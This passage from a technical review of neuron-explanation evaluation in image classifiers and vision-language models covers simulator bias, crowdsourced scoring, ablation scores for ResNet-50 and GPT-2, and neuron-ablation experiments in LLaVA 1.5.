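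So a simulator can be good enough to compare methods but not to measure how well a neuron is explained. Nobody knows how much higher the scores would be with a perfect simulator, because the experiment only compares two imperfect ones.

### Mistakes that explainer and simulator share

The drop is largest for the linear explanations that use SigLIP to find concepts. In ResNet-50 their lead over the label-based version halves, from 0.085 to 0.042. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find its explanations, loses the least. One would expect both results if a simulator gives higher scores to explanations from a related model.

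Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models. An explainer might misunderstand a word, or use words as a code that makes no sense to people, and a simulator with the same misunderstanding would still predict the right activations. The explanation would then get a high score but mislead a human reader.

The SigLIP-based explanation of one randomly picked ResNet-50 neuron lists ocarina, birdhouse, rodent and harmonica. Ocarinas, birdhouses and harmonicas all have small dark holes, so the neuron may respond to the holes instead of the objects. If SigLIP's estimates for "ocarina" also rise whenever a picture contains such holes, both the explainer and the simulator will treat the word as a good description.

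Their explainer and simulator are different models from the same family, SigLIP. They also tried CLIP as the explainer with SigLIP as the simulator, which scored 0.324 on ResNet-50. They don't report a score for CLIP in both roles. If shared mistakes had no effect and the two losses in score multiplied, that combination would score about 0.25. A clearly higher score would indicate that using the same family for both roles raises the score.

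For visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 this bias should be small, because GPT-4o writes the explanations and Grounded SAM 2 applies them. GPT-4o does both for text neurons, so shared mistakes might account for part of their higher average score.

### People in place of the simulator

People can also judge whether a picture fits an explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) crowdsources these judgments on a large scale for image classifiers. It is the final version of a study that first appeared in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

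The study covers 100 random neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of ViT-B/16. After an automated comparison with SigLIP, the researchers kept five methods: linear explanations limited to one concept, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. MAIA is a language-model agent that can look at a neuron's top images, generate new ones and edit them. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 photographs and selected those that contained the concept. The score is the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations.

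Each explanation needed 180 photographs. As in the first version, the researchers used activations and SigLIP to choose informative photographs and weighted the results, but they now estimate a saving of about 13-fold instead of 30-fold.

If SigLIP detects a concept poorly, the selection becomes less efficient, but the weights still correct for it. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* tests this on all 2,048 neurons of the ResNet-50 layer, pairing each neuron with the ImageNet label or broader category that fits it best. Where SigLIP detected the concept almost perfectly, guided selection cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 27% with or without guidance.

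The same check gives a rare direct measurement of simulator error, because the labels show where SigLIP is wrong. SigLIP had an AUC above 0.95 for 69% of the neurons' concepts, but below 0.8 for 21%. For about a fifth of the neurons, a well-chosen explanation would therefore probably score badly because SigLIP can't apply it. Oikarinen and Weng use a larger SigLIP model as their simulator, and it may do better. Some of the failures may come from the category names. Oikarinen and Weng mention "leporid", the term for rabbits and hares, as a word that is hard for a simulator to interpret.

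#### How the study handled mistakes by workers

Workers make mistakes too. In a trial with ten neurons, 600 photographs per neuron and nine workers per photograph, 23% of the individual answers disagreed with the ImageNet labels. At that error rate, most of the photographs a worker selects for a rare concept will be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 photographs contain a ground beetle, the worker will select about 8 of them and about 228 others. A majority vote among three such workers is still wrong 13% of the time.

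The researchers therefore estimate the probability that the concept is present from all the answers and from how common it is likely to be. If each worker errs independently with probability $\eta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after rating} = \text{odds before rating} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

With $\eta$ = 0.23, the factor in brackets is 3.35. The version that relies only on people starts from an assumed probability of 5%. Two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it to 15%, and three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. The hybrid version starts from SigLIP's estimate for each photograph. If that estimate is 80%, two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it to 93%.

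With three workers per photograph, evaluating each explanation cost $2.16, and evaluating all 1,000 combinations of neuron and method cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random selection and majority voting would have cost about $90,000.

#### Whether people and SigLIP agree

The table compares the mean scores. The automated scores cover all the neurons in each layer, except for MAIA, which was too expensive to run on more than 100.

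| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, hybrid | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people | ViT-B/16, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one concept | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
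| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The hybrid scores contain SigLIP's estimates, so they aren't an independent check on it. On ViT-B/16 they rank the methods exactly as SigLIP does. The scores from people alone are a fairer comparison, and they agree with SigLIP on the top two methods for both classifiers. On ViT-B/16, people rank the other three methods in the opposite order to SigLIP, though the differences are about as large as the standard errors. When only people judge, the lead of linear explanations over CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant on either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

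The lower scores from people don't prove that SigLIP's are too high, because workers' mistakes also lower a correlation and the statistical correction can't remove them all. The scores also depend on how the rating was done. In the first version, with a different number of workers and photographs, Oikarinen and colleagues got 0.178 instead of 0.126 from people alone for the linear explanations of ResNet-50.

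In the trial with known labels, SigLIP alone estimated the true correlation about as accurately as 800 human judgements per neuron. The main study collected 540 per neuron, so for concepts like these, paid workers at that budget are a slightly worse simulator than SigLIP. The trial favours SigLIP somewhat, because the researchers chose ImageNet classes with clear meanings and SigLIP's calibration also used ImageNet labels. Workers who can't tell beetle species apart may do better on everyday words than on species names.

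The supplement includes a test that doesn't use a simulator. For each class in another dataset, such as a scene type in Places365, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons found through linear explanations did best on all three datasets, but on Places365 their mean AUC was 0.727, against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect. This supports linear explanations' first place in the SigLIP ranking, but the margin is much smaller than the correlations suggest.

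### Could a newer model replace the segmentation model?

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not locate objects reliably when they tried it as a visual simulator, but they give no error rate. Their project began in March 2024, so the finding concerns models now several generations old.

None of the studies discussed here has repeated the attempt with a newer model, so it is unclear whether the obstacle still exists, though Chiaburu and colleagues expect the latest models to succeed. Researchers could check without much difficulty by asking a current model which cells of a grid contain a named object and comparing its answers with outlines drawn by people. If the model did well, it could also predict graded activations and take into account whether a person is holding something.

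A newer segmentation model that accepts text, such as Meta's SAM 3, might draw better outlines than Grounded SAM 2. But as long as the prediction is a mask, even the correct outline of the lamp in the eight-patch example would score 0.49.

Another way around the obstacle is to give the model an easier task. For language models, the research group EleutherAI uses a test called detection, in which a model reads an explanation and a few excerpts and picks the ones that activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in the excerpts are marked, and the model decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI reports that detection is easier than simulation and that smaller models can do it reliably.

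Fuzzing would be easy to adapt to images. The simulator would be shown a photograph with some patches uncovered and decide whether they fit the explanation. It would not have to find the patches itself, and GPT-4o is already given such pictures when it writes explanations. The result would be less detailed than a correlation over 576 patches, since it would only show whether the simulator can tell the real activation map from a false one.

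Researchers could also train a simulator on pairs of explanations and real activations. This should teach it, for example, how activations fade towards the edge of an object. But it might also learn that many neurons fire on the main subject of a photograph, and then predict that pattern regardless of the explanation. Scores would then rise even though the explanations were no better.

### Controls that separate the causes

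Replacing the segmentation model's masks with outlines drawn by people would show how much the model's errors lower the score. COCO already includes such outlines for 80 kinds of object, among them trains, zebras and cakes, so explanations that name one of these need no new outlines. For "people holding or interacting with objects", someone would have to mark which people fit the description. If volunteers also rated each patch from 0 to 10, comparing the scores from their ratings with the scores from their outlines would show how much using a binary mask lowers the score.

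When a unit's function is known, the correct explanation is not in doubt. The output neuron for beagles in an image classifier should respond to beagles, so if "beagle" scores badly, the likely causes are the simulator and the classifier's own errors. Metric tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest that the simulator is responsible for a substantial share of low scores. On ImageNet with broader categories, the result for the correlation metric fell from 0.94 with labels to 0.70 with SigLIP's judgements, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

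LLaVA 1.5 has no visual neurons of known function, but researchers could construct artificial ones. They could use COCO's outlines of trains to calculate how much of each patch a train covers, and treat these numbers as the activations of an imaginary train neuron. They would then give Grounded SAM 2 the explanation "trains", and only its own errors and the limits of a mask could keep the score below 1.

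The third control, the baseline with shuffled explanations, needs some care for visual neurons. If the borrowed explanation is "trains" and the photograph contains no trains, the mask is empty and gives no score. It would be better to borrow explanations that name something else in the same photograph.

Together, these controls could separate the causes of a low score. In a hypothetical case, a set of visual neurons averages 0.10 with shuffled explanations, 0.16 with GPT-4o's explanations and Grounded SAM 2, and 0.20 when people draw the outlines for the same explanations. When people also search for the best phrase for each neuron, the average rises to 0.35. The segmentation model would account for 0.04 of the loss and GPT-4o's choice of phrase for 0.15. Most of the remaining 0.65 would come from neurons whose activations don't follow the outline of anything a short phrase can name.

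## What happens when predicted activations are put back into the model?

Ablation scoring tests an explanation by replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the network runs, then measuring how much the output changes. If the explanation captures what the neuron does, the output should hardly change. OpenAI proposed this score in 2023 alongside the correlation score, and Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard of the two.

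### The formula

Oikarinen and Weng adapted the score to image classifiers. It compares three runs of the classifier on each photograph: one with the neuron's real activation, one with the simulated activation, and one with the neuron's mean activation. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Let $L(x)$, $L_{sim}(x)$ and $L_{mean}(x)$ be the three losses on photograph $x$. The ablation score is

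$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{sim}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{mean}(x) - L(x)|}$$

An invented example with four photographs shows the arithmetic:

| Photograph | Loss, real | Loss, simulated | Loss, mean | Change, simulated | Change, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

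The changes add up to 0.40 for the simulated activations and 0.80 for the mean, so the score is 0.5. Both replacements improve the classifier's answer on the second photograph, but they still count as changes because the simulated neuron is supposed to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the loss on every photograph unchanged. A score of 0 means that they change the loss as much as the mean activation does, so the explanation gives no improvement over the mean. The score is negative if the simulated activations change the loss more than the mean does.

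A baseline that replaces a neuron's activation with its mean removes only the variation between images, which is what an explanation should predict. If the baseline were zero, a simulator that always predicted the mean could score well without using the explanation. Researchers sometimes replace the activation with one from a different input, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls resample ablation.

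The formula also divides by the neuron's own effect, so a neuron that barely influences the classifier can score as high as one that influences it strongly. The score is undefined for a neuron with no influence.

### How the two versions differ

OpenAI studied a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. Instead of the change in loss, its score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered and the original probabilities, averaged over the tokens of a text. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, the divergence is

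$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the same measure on language models and gives its range as 0 to about 0.693 with natural logarithms.

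This measure can be computed without a correct answer, and it can change when the loss does not. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a beagle a probability of 0.6 for "beagle", and replacing an activation moves 0.3 of the probability from "basset hound" to "red fox". The loss depends only on the 0.6, so it stays the same, but the divergence rises. Oikarinen and Weng still preferred the loss because it is more relevant to classification, and their photographs came with labels.

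The versions also rescale the predictions differently. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, but an activation that is ten times too large would badly distort the model's output. Both versions therefore replace the neuron's activation with $c \cdot s + d$, where $s$ is the raw prediction and $c$ and $d$ are fitted for each explanation.

OpenAI calculates them from averages. If $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real activations, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ those of the predictions, and $\rho$ their correlation, then

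$$c = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}, \qquad d = \mu_a - c \, \mu_s$$

These values minimise the squared error. Suppose the real activations have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the predictions have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation is 0.4. Then $c$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 0.42. A photograph that certainly contains the concept gets an activation of 1.22, and one that certainly doesn't gets 0.42. With a weaker correlation, both activations would be closer to the real mean.

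If the predictions are negatively correlated with the real activations, $\rho$ is negative, so $c$ is too, and the rescaling reverses the predictions so that they rise and fall with the real activations. An explanation that describes exactly the images on which the neuron is inactive could therefore get a high ablation score, although its correlation would be close to −1.

Oikarinen and Weng choose $c$ and $d$ by gradient descent to maximize the ablation score on one set of photographs, then calculate the final score on a separate set of 10,000. The gradient descent takes 100 passes through the first set for each explanation. For neurons near the output, this takes only a few seconds each, but for earlier layers they recommend OpenAI's formula.

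### Scores for ResNet-50 and GPT-2

The table gives the mean ablation scores for the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, with both ways of rescaling.

| Explanation method | Gradient descent | OpenAI's formula |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Network Dissection | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Linear, labels | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.073 | 0.060 |

Even the best method removes only about 7% of the disturbance caused by substituting the mean. Gradient descent raises every score by between 15% and 49% but doesn't change the methods' ranking, which is the same as their ranking by correlation score.

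Explanations of text neurons did no better. According to Oikarinen and Weng, OpenAI found that most of its explanations scored very close to 0 on random text. The ResNet-50 scores are comparable in that the 10,000 test photographs were also a random sample.

OpenAI used ablation scoring sparingly because it requires extra runs of GPT-2 XL for each neuron. Correlation scoring needs only the neurons' activations from GPT-2 XL, and one run on a text gives these for all 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI therefore relied mostly on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy.

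### Why a fair correlation gives a poor ablation score

Oikarinen and Weng plotted the two scores against each other and found a clear quadratic relationship across all the explanation methods. They don't derive it, but the following calculation, which is not theirs, may explain where it comes from.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean causes a typical error of $\sigma_a$, the standard deviation of the activations. With OpenAI's rescaling, predictions that have a correlation of $\rho$ with the real activations still leave a typical error of $\sigma_a\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If the loss moves in proportion to the error, then

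$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2} \quad \text{for small } \rho$$

The linear explanations based on SigLIP had a mean correlation of 0.377, which implies a score of 0.074; the measured score was 0.073. The linear explanations based on labels had a mean correlation of 0.292, which implies a score of 0.044; the measured score was 0.043.

The proportionality is plausible in this layer because ResNet-50 multiplies these activations by fixed weights to get a score for each class. An error in one activation therefore shifts every class score in exact proportion to its size, and a small shift in the scores changes the loss almost in proportion. The calculation also assumes that the loss is no more sensitive on badly predicted images than on others, and that the two kinds of error have similarly shaped distributions.

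The formula fits the weaker methods less well. It gives 0.018 for CLIP-Dissect (the measured score was 0.022), 0.008 for Network Dissection (measured 0.017) and 0.004 for MILAN (measured 0.014). Part of the gap comes from applying the formula to an average correlation, because a few well-explained neurons raise the average of $\rho^2$ far more than the average of $\rho$. Judging by the margins of error that Oikarinen and Weng report, the correlations for MILAN have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across neurons. Allowing for this doubles the estimate for MILAN to 0.008.

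Gradient descent may account for the rest. Most images activate a neuron only weakly, so a constant somewhat below the mean is closer to the typical activation and probably changes the loss less than the mean does. Gradient descent can find that constant by adjusting $d$, even when the explanation is worthless.

The close match for the two linear methods is probably partly luck. The calculation assumes OpenAI's rescaling, and with that rescaling the two methods scored 0.060 and 0.033, about a fifth and a quarter below the estimates, respectively. The formula explains the shape of the curve better than its exact height.

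If the curve continued upwards, a correlation of 0.5 would give an ablation score of only 0.13, and halving the disturbance would require a correlation of 0.87. OpenAI's version should give higher scores. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the error, so there is no square root and the score is about $\rho^2$. An explanation with a correlation of 0.8 would score 0.64 in OpenAI's version and 0.40 in Oikarinen and Weng's, so it makes little sense to compare scores from the two.

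### Which images carry a neuron's effect

An explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strongest activations could still score badly if the network depends on the neuron's weaker ones. To find out which activations matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and ran the classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the neuron's effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a share of the classifier's total. They then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the effects, whether helpful or harmful.

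| Photographs with the highest activations | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% has about eight times the effect of an average one, but these photographs are too few to contribute much to the total. The top 10% account for only 31% of the effect, and the rest comes from photographs that most explanation methods never use.

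These shares depend heavily on the choice of zero as the replacement value. In the ResNet-50 explanations that Oikarinen and Weng print, the constant term lies between about 0.4 and 0.55, so a photograph with none of the listed concepts still has a predicted activation of around 0.5. Setting the neuron to zero removes that baseline from every photograph, including those on which the neuron's activation is no higher than the baseline.

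Consider an invented neuron with an activation of 5 on 0.2% of photographs and 0.5 on the rest. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, setting the neuron to zero gives the top 0.2% of photographs 2% of the total effect. Setting it to its mean of 0.509 gives them 50%, because the activation on the other photographs hardly changes. Real neurons don't separate photographs this sharply. In several of the printed examples, photographs ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% have activations of roughly 1 to 3, well above the usual level, so they would contribute to the effect under either replacement. Oikarinen and Weng don't report the shares for replacement with the mean, but the top photographs' share would probably be larger than with zero.

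The ablation scores, which use a mean baseline instead of zero, also support fitting explanations to the whole range of activations. Linear explanations do this and score up to 0.073, while CLIP-Dissect, which writes its explanations from the top 100 photographs, scores 0.022. Some of that advantage comes from listing several concepts, but the extra concepts often describe the middle of the range, such as dogs, which weakly activate the snowmobile neuron.

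Huang and colleagues found errors in OpenAI's explanations, many of which probably involved weak activations. If weak activations account for much of a text neuron's effect too, an explanation that leaves them out is seriously incomplete.

The ResNet-50 result also bears on the visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5, because Xu and colleagues wrote and tested their explanations on each neuron's top-activating photographs. The ResNet-50 percentages don't apply directly, since a visual neuron has 576 activations per image and even a top photograph contains many inactive patches. But a good score on those photographs is little evidence of how well an explanation works on the rest of the dataset, and nobody has measured how much of a visual neuron's effect comes from those other images.

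### Replacing a whole layer

Ablation scoring changes only one neuron. Two studies of language models replaced many units at once, which is much harder because the errors add up.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The researchers simulated a sparse autoencoder's features, converted them back into the vector that the layer normally passes on, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. The explanations were token patterns found by the N2G algorithm, which take much less compute to simulate than sentences. The researchers multiplied each prediction by a fitted constant without adding an offset, so predictions of zero stayed at zero. The simulated features preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. Autoencoders with more features, and fewer of them active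 at once, did better.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the same with explanations in English. They first replaced one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small text-only model, with a transcoder, which is a wider network that imitates the layer using rarely active features. This transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. Llama 3 8B then used each feature's explanation and the text to predict how active the feature would be on the last token.

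With all the features simulated, Pythia predicted text about as well as an earlier version that had seen only 10–15% of the training data. Setting the layer's output to zero had a similar effect. The transcoder accounts for part of the loss, since even with the transcoder's real activations, the model only matched a version that had seen 25% of the data.

The main problem was false positives. A simulator that correctly identifies 99% of inactive features still wrongly marks about 320 of the 32,768 features as active, ten times the number that should be. Paulo and Belrose's simulator correctly identified only about 80% of them, which means roughly 6,500 false positives per token. They adjusted each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its real activations. This set most of the false positives to zero, but it also set many features to zero that should have been active. Without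 this correction, the model was hardly better than an untrained one.

Correlations computed on top-and-random samples largely miss such errors. Paulo and Belrose conclude that explanations need to say more precisely when a feature is inactive. They expected fitting the correction on more text to help too, but the test had already required 327 million predictions for 10,000 short texts.

Natural language autoencoders reconstruct a whole activation vector instead of predicting its features one by one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how one adapted copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector. The reconstructed vector could be put directly back into the model. But the description is of one vector on one input, so it does not explain what a particular neuron does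 in general.

### What the test would require in a vision-language model

Nobody appears to have published an ablation score for an explanation in a vision-language model. Xu and colleagues score their explanations of visual neurons by correlation alone.

The closest work intervenes in the model to write explanations rather than to test them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gave a blank white image to two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. It added the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature at every position inside the image encoder, then asked the model what it saw. For one feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries, while the explanation written from top-activating images was a bird on a branch among blossoms.

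Steering separates a feature from things that often appear beside it, but the resulting explanations predict activations less well than those from top images. Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each explanation and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, they did in 68% of comparisons when the explanations came from steering alone, 79% when they came from top images overlaid with activation maps, and 84% when the two methods were combined. As controls, the researchers also added random directions and the directions of other features. The resulting explanations scored much worse, so the original explanations did depend on the feature.

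An ablation score for the visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 would need a measure for generated text. It would be better to let the model answer once with its real activations and keep that answer fixed than to compare two finished answers, because one changed word early on can change everything after it. Researchers would then feed the same answer back in twice, once with the neuron's simulated activations and once with its mean activation, and compare the probabilities for each next token with the original ones. OpenAI's version of the score would apply without modification.

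The mask from Grounded SAM 2 would need rescaling. Since it contains only zeros and ones, OpenAI's formula would convert it to two values, the neuron's average activation inside the masks and its average outside them. A lamp neuron might get 3.1 on every patch of a lamp and 0.2 everywhere else. Researchers would have to fit these values to the raw activations, because Xu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 10 discards negative activations. The baseline mean should come from visual tokens only.

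The score also depends on the prompt. A neuron that responds to lamps may have no effect on the answer to "What colour is the bus?", and dividing by an effect close to zero gives a meaningless score. Asking for a detailed description of the whole image would be safer, because most objects in the image could then affect the output.

In the last of LLaVA 1.5's 32 blocks, replacing a neuron's activations on visual tokens cannot change the generated text, whatever the prompt. A feed-forward neuron works on each token separately, and no attention layer follows the last block to carry the neuron's output from the image patches to the text. The score is therefore undefined for these neurons.

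Computation would be a smaller obstacle than it was for OpenAI if researchers tested only a sample. Testing 800 visual neurons on 100 photographs each would take 160,000 altered runs, half with simulated activations and half with the mean activation. The image encoder and the blocks before the neuron need to run only once per photograph.

The score would probably be very low. If OpenAI's version of the score is roughly $\rho^2$, the mean correlation of 0.160 for visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 corresponds to about 0.026. Changing one neuron among 352,256 may shift the probabilities by little more than rounding error, so researchers might have to replace the activations of many visual neurons together and score the whole group. They would then face Paulo and Belrose's problem, in which false alarms from hundreds of masks add up on the same patches.

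## Does a well-explained neuron matter to the model's answers?

Neuron ablation, unlike ablation scoring, doesn't require an explanation. Researchers set the activations of one neuron or a group of neurons to zero or to their mean, then measure how much worse the model does on a task.

Removing any large group of neurons is likely to lower the model's score, so the test is repeated with random groups of the same size. Let $P_S$ be the score with the chosen neurons removed and $P_R$ the average score with a random group removed. The difference $P_R - P_S$ is positive if the chosen neurons matter more than neurons in general, and negative if they matter less.

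### Removing neurons by type

Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLaVA to see how much it depends on its "unknown" neurons, which respond weakly to both images and text. They removed either unknown neurons or random ones, ran the model on 1,000 items from COCO, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The intact model scored 65.6.

| Share of neurons removed | Score without unknown neurons | Score without random neurons | $P_R - P_S$ |
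|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 | −1.2 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 | −4.6 |

The unknown neurons matter less than average, but removing them still lowers the model's score. Removing the larger group lowers it by 6.7 points, about three fifths of the drop from removing random neurons. If GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gap could easily be chance, but the 4.6-point gap is less likely to be.

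The label "unknown" may also cover neurons that fire strongly on small details, which the model could well need. Only 5.7% of LLaVA 1.5's neurons clearly belong to this type, so the larger group must also include less clear cases.

This experiment tests the neuron categories, not the explanations. To test the explanations, Xu and colleagues would have had to compare the damage from removing neurons with high simulation scores to the damage from removing neurons with low scores.

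### Five neurons that stop LLaVA 1.5

Randomly removing about 51,000 neurons lowered LLaVA's score by 11 points. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) stopped the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 from producing any meaningful text by removing "as few as four" neurons. Their paper, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026.

Those four are entries in the outputs of LLaVA 1.5's feed-forward layers, not feed-forward neurons of the kind that Xu and colleagues explain. Each layer combines its neurons' activations into 4,096 output numbers, and every neuron can contribute to each number. The corresponding count for feed-forward neurons is five, with three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, where layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

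To find neurons the model depends on, Lu and colleagues showed it 300 photographs from each of ten ImageNet categories, such as dogs, cups and trains, and asked it to describe the object. They ranked the neurons by the average size of their activations and removed them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model failed. They tested the model on 100 further photographs per category using perplexity, which rises as the model gives a text lower probability, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an answer matches the image.

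Removing the first four neurons lowered the CLIP score for photographs of cars from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed stable. Removing the fifth raised perplexity from between 2 and 3.3 to more than 7,000 in every category, and the model produced only empty answers. Removing the same five neurons caused this collapse in all ten categories and also on prompts without an image, so these neurons have no specifically visual role.

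Removing five random neurons instead had a negligible effect, but this is a weak control because removing so few random neurons would rarely do anything noticeable. A stricter control would remove other neurons with nearly as large activations.

The collapse also complicates larger random controls. A random group containing 14.6% of the neurons has a 55% chance of including at least one of the five, so two such groups could do quite different amounts of damage. Researchers need to average the results over several random groups.

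InstructBLIP, another vision-language model of similar size, is much less fragile. Lu and colleagues had to remove between 1,200 and 10,600 feed-forward neurons, depending on the category. In LLaVA, they had to remove 17–30% of the candidate neurons in the image encoder, or 61–97% of those in the connecting network, before the descriptions stopped matching the images. Perplexity then rose at most fivefold, so the model could still write fluently, but its descriptions were wrong. They note that their search may not find the smallest possible set of neurons, and that larger models may behave differently.

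### Finding neurons that matter for a task

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, looked for neurons that matter to particular tasks. They applied their method, HONES, to four tasks on the same COCO photographs: answering questions, reading text, captioning, and retrieval (picking the right caption from 50 candidates). They used 7,000 photographs to find the neurons and 3,000 others to test them.

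HONES first identifies which attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, matter for a task. Wang and colleagues replace each head's output with the mean output of the other heads in its layer and measure how much the task score falls.

The next step estimates how much each neuron supports the correct answer. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation, $w_{out}$ the vector of weights through which it affects the rest of the model, and $u_y$ a vector that represents the words of the correct answer $y$. The contribution is

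$$c = a \, (w_{out} \cdot u_y)$$

For example, if the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the contribution $c$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues then disturb each important head in turn and recalculate $c$. If $c$ falls to 0.2, the neuron scores the difference, 0.4, for that head. If $c$ rises, the neuron scores 0. The neuron's importance is the average of these scores over heads and photographs, with more weight on the more important heads.

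The researchers removed the top 1% of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA 1.5, and compared the damage with that from removing 1% chosen in other ways. The table shows how much each model's score fell, as a percentage of its original score.

| How they chose the neurons | LLaVA 1.5, questions | LLaVA 1.5, mean of four tasks | Qwen2.5-VL, questions | Qwen2.5-VL, mean of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
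| HONES | 27.3 | 18.4 | 36.5 | 21.9 |
| HONES without attention heads | 10.2 | 5.3 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Largest mean activation | 6.8 | 8.9 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Most often active | 11.3 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Least predictable activity | 3.2 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Neurons with large or frequent activations usually matter more than random ones, but much less than the neurons HONES selects. So a strong response to the input is a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

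Some of the figures look unreliable. For the three rankings based on activation alone, the paper reports the same text-reading results for both models, to two decimal places. In a repeat of the experiment on other datasets, the largest drop for each task exactly equals a figure from Qwen2.5-VL's main results. These matches look like copying errors, so the question-answering columns are more reliable than the averages, and the repeat adds little support.

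HONES is also limited by its use of each neuron's activation on the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. That token is text, so a visual neuron's contribution there will usually be close to zero, even if later attention layers carry its output from the image patches to the answer. The top 1% therefore probably includes few of the neurons that Xu and colleagues explained.

### Damage to one task and not another

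Many of the selected neurons are important for only one task. Wang and colleagues removed these groups separately and measured the percentage fall on all four tasks. The results for LLaVA 1.5 are fairly selective:

| Important only for | Questions | Reading text | Captioning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reading text | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Captioning | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
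| Retrieval | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Removing a group of neurons hurts performance most on that group's own task, and removing some groups slightly improves performance on the other tasks. General damage to the model could not produce this pattern. But a task such as captioning involves every kind of object, so the table doesn't show whether any neuron matters for a particular concept.

In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) used a finer division. They tested three models on questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups, all in English so that differences in language wouldn't affect the results. One question asks at which festival people usually eat the Indian sweet in the picture.

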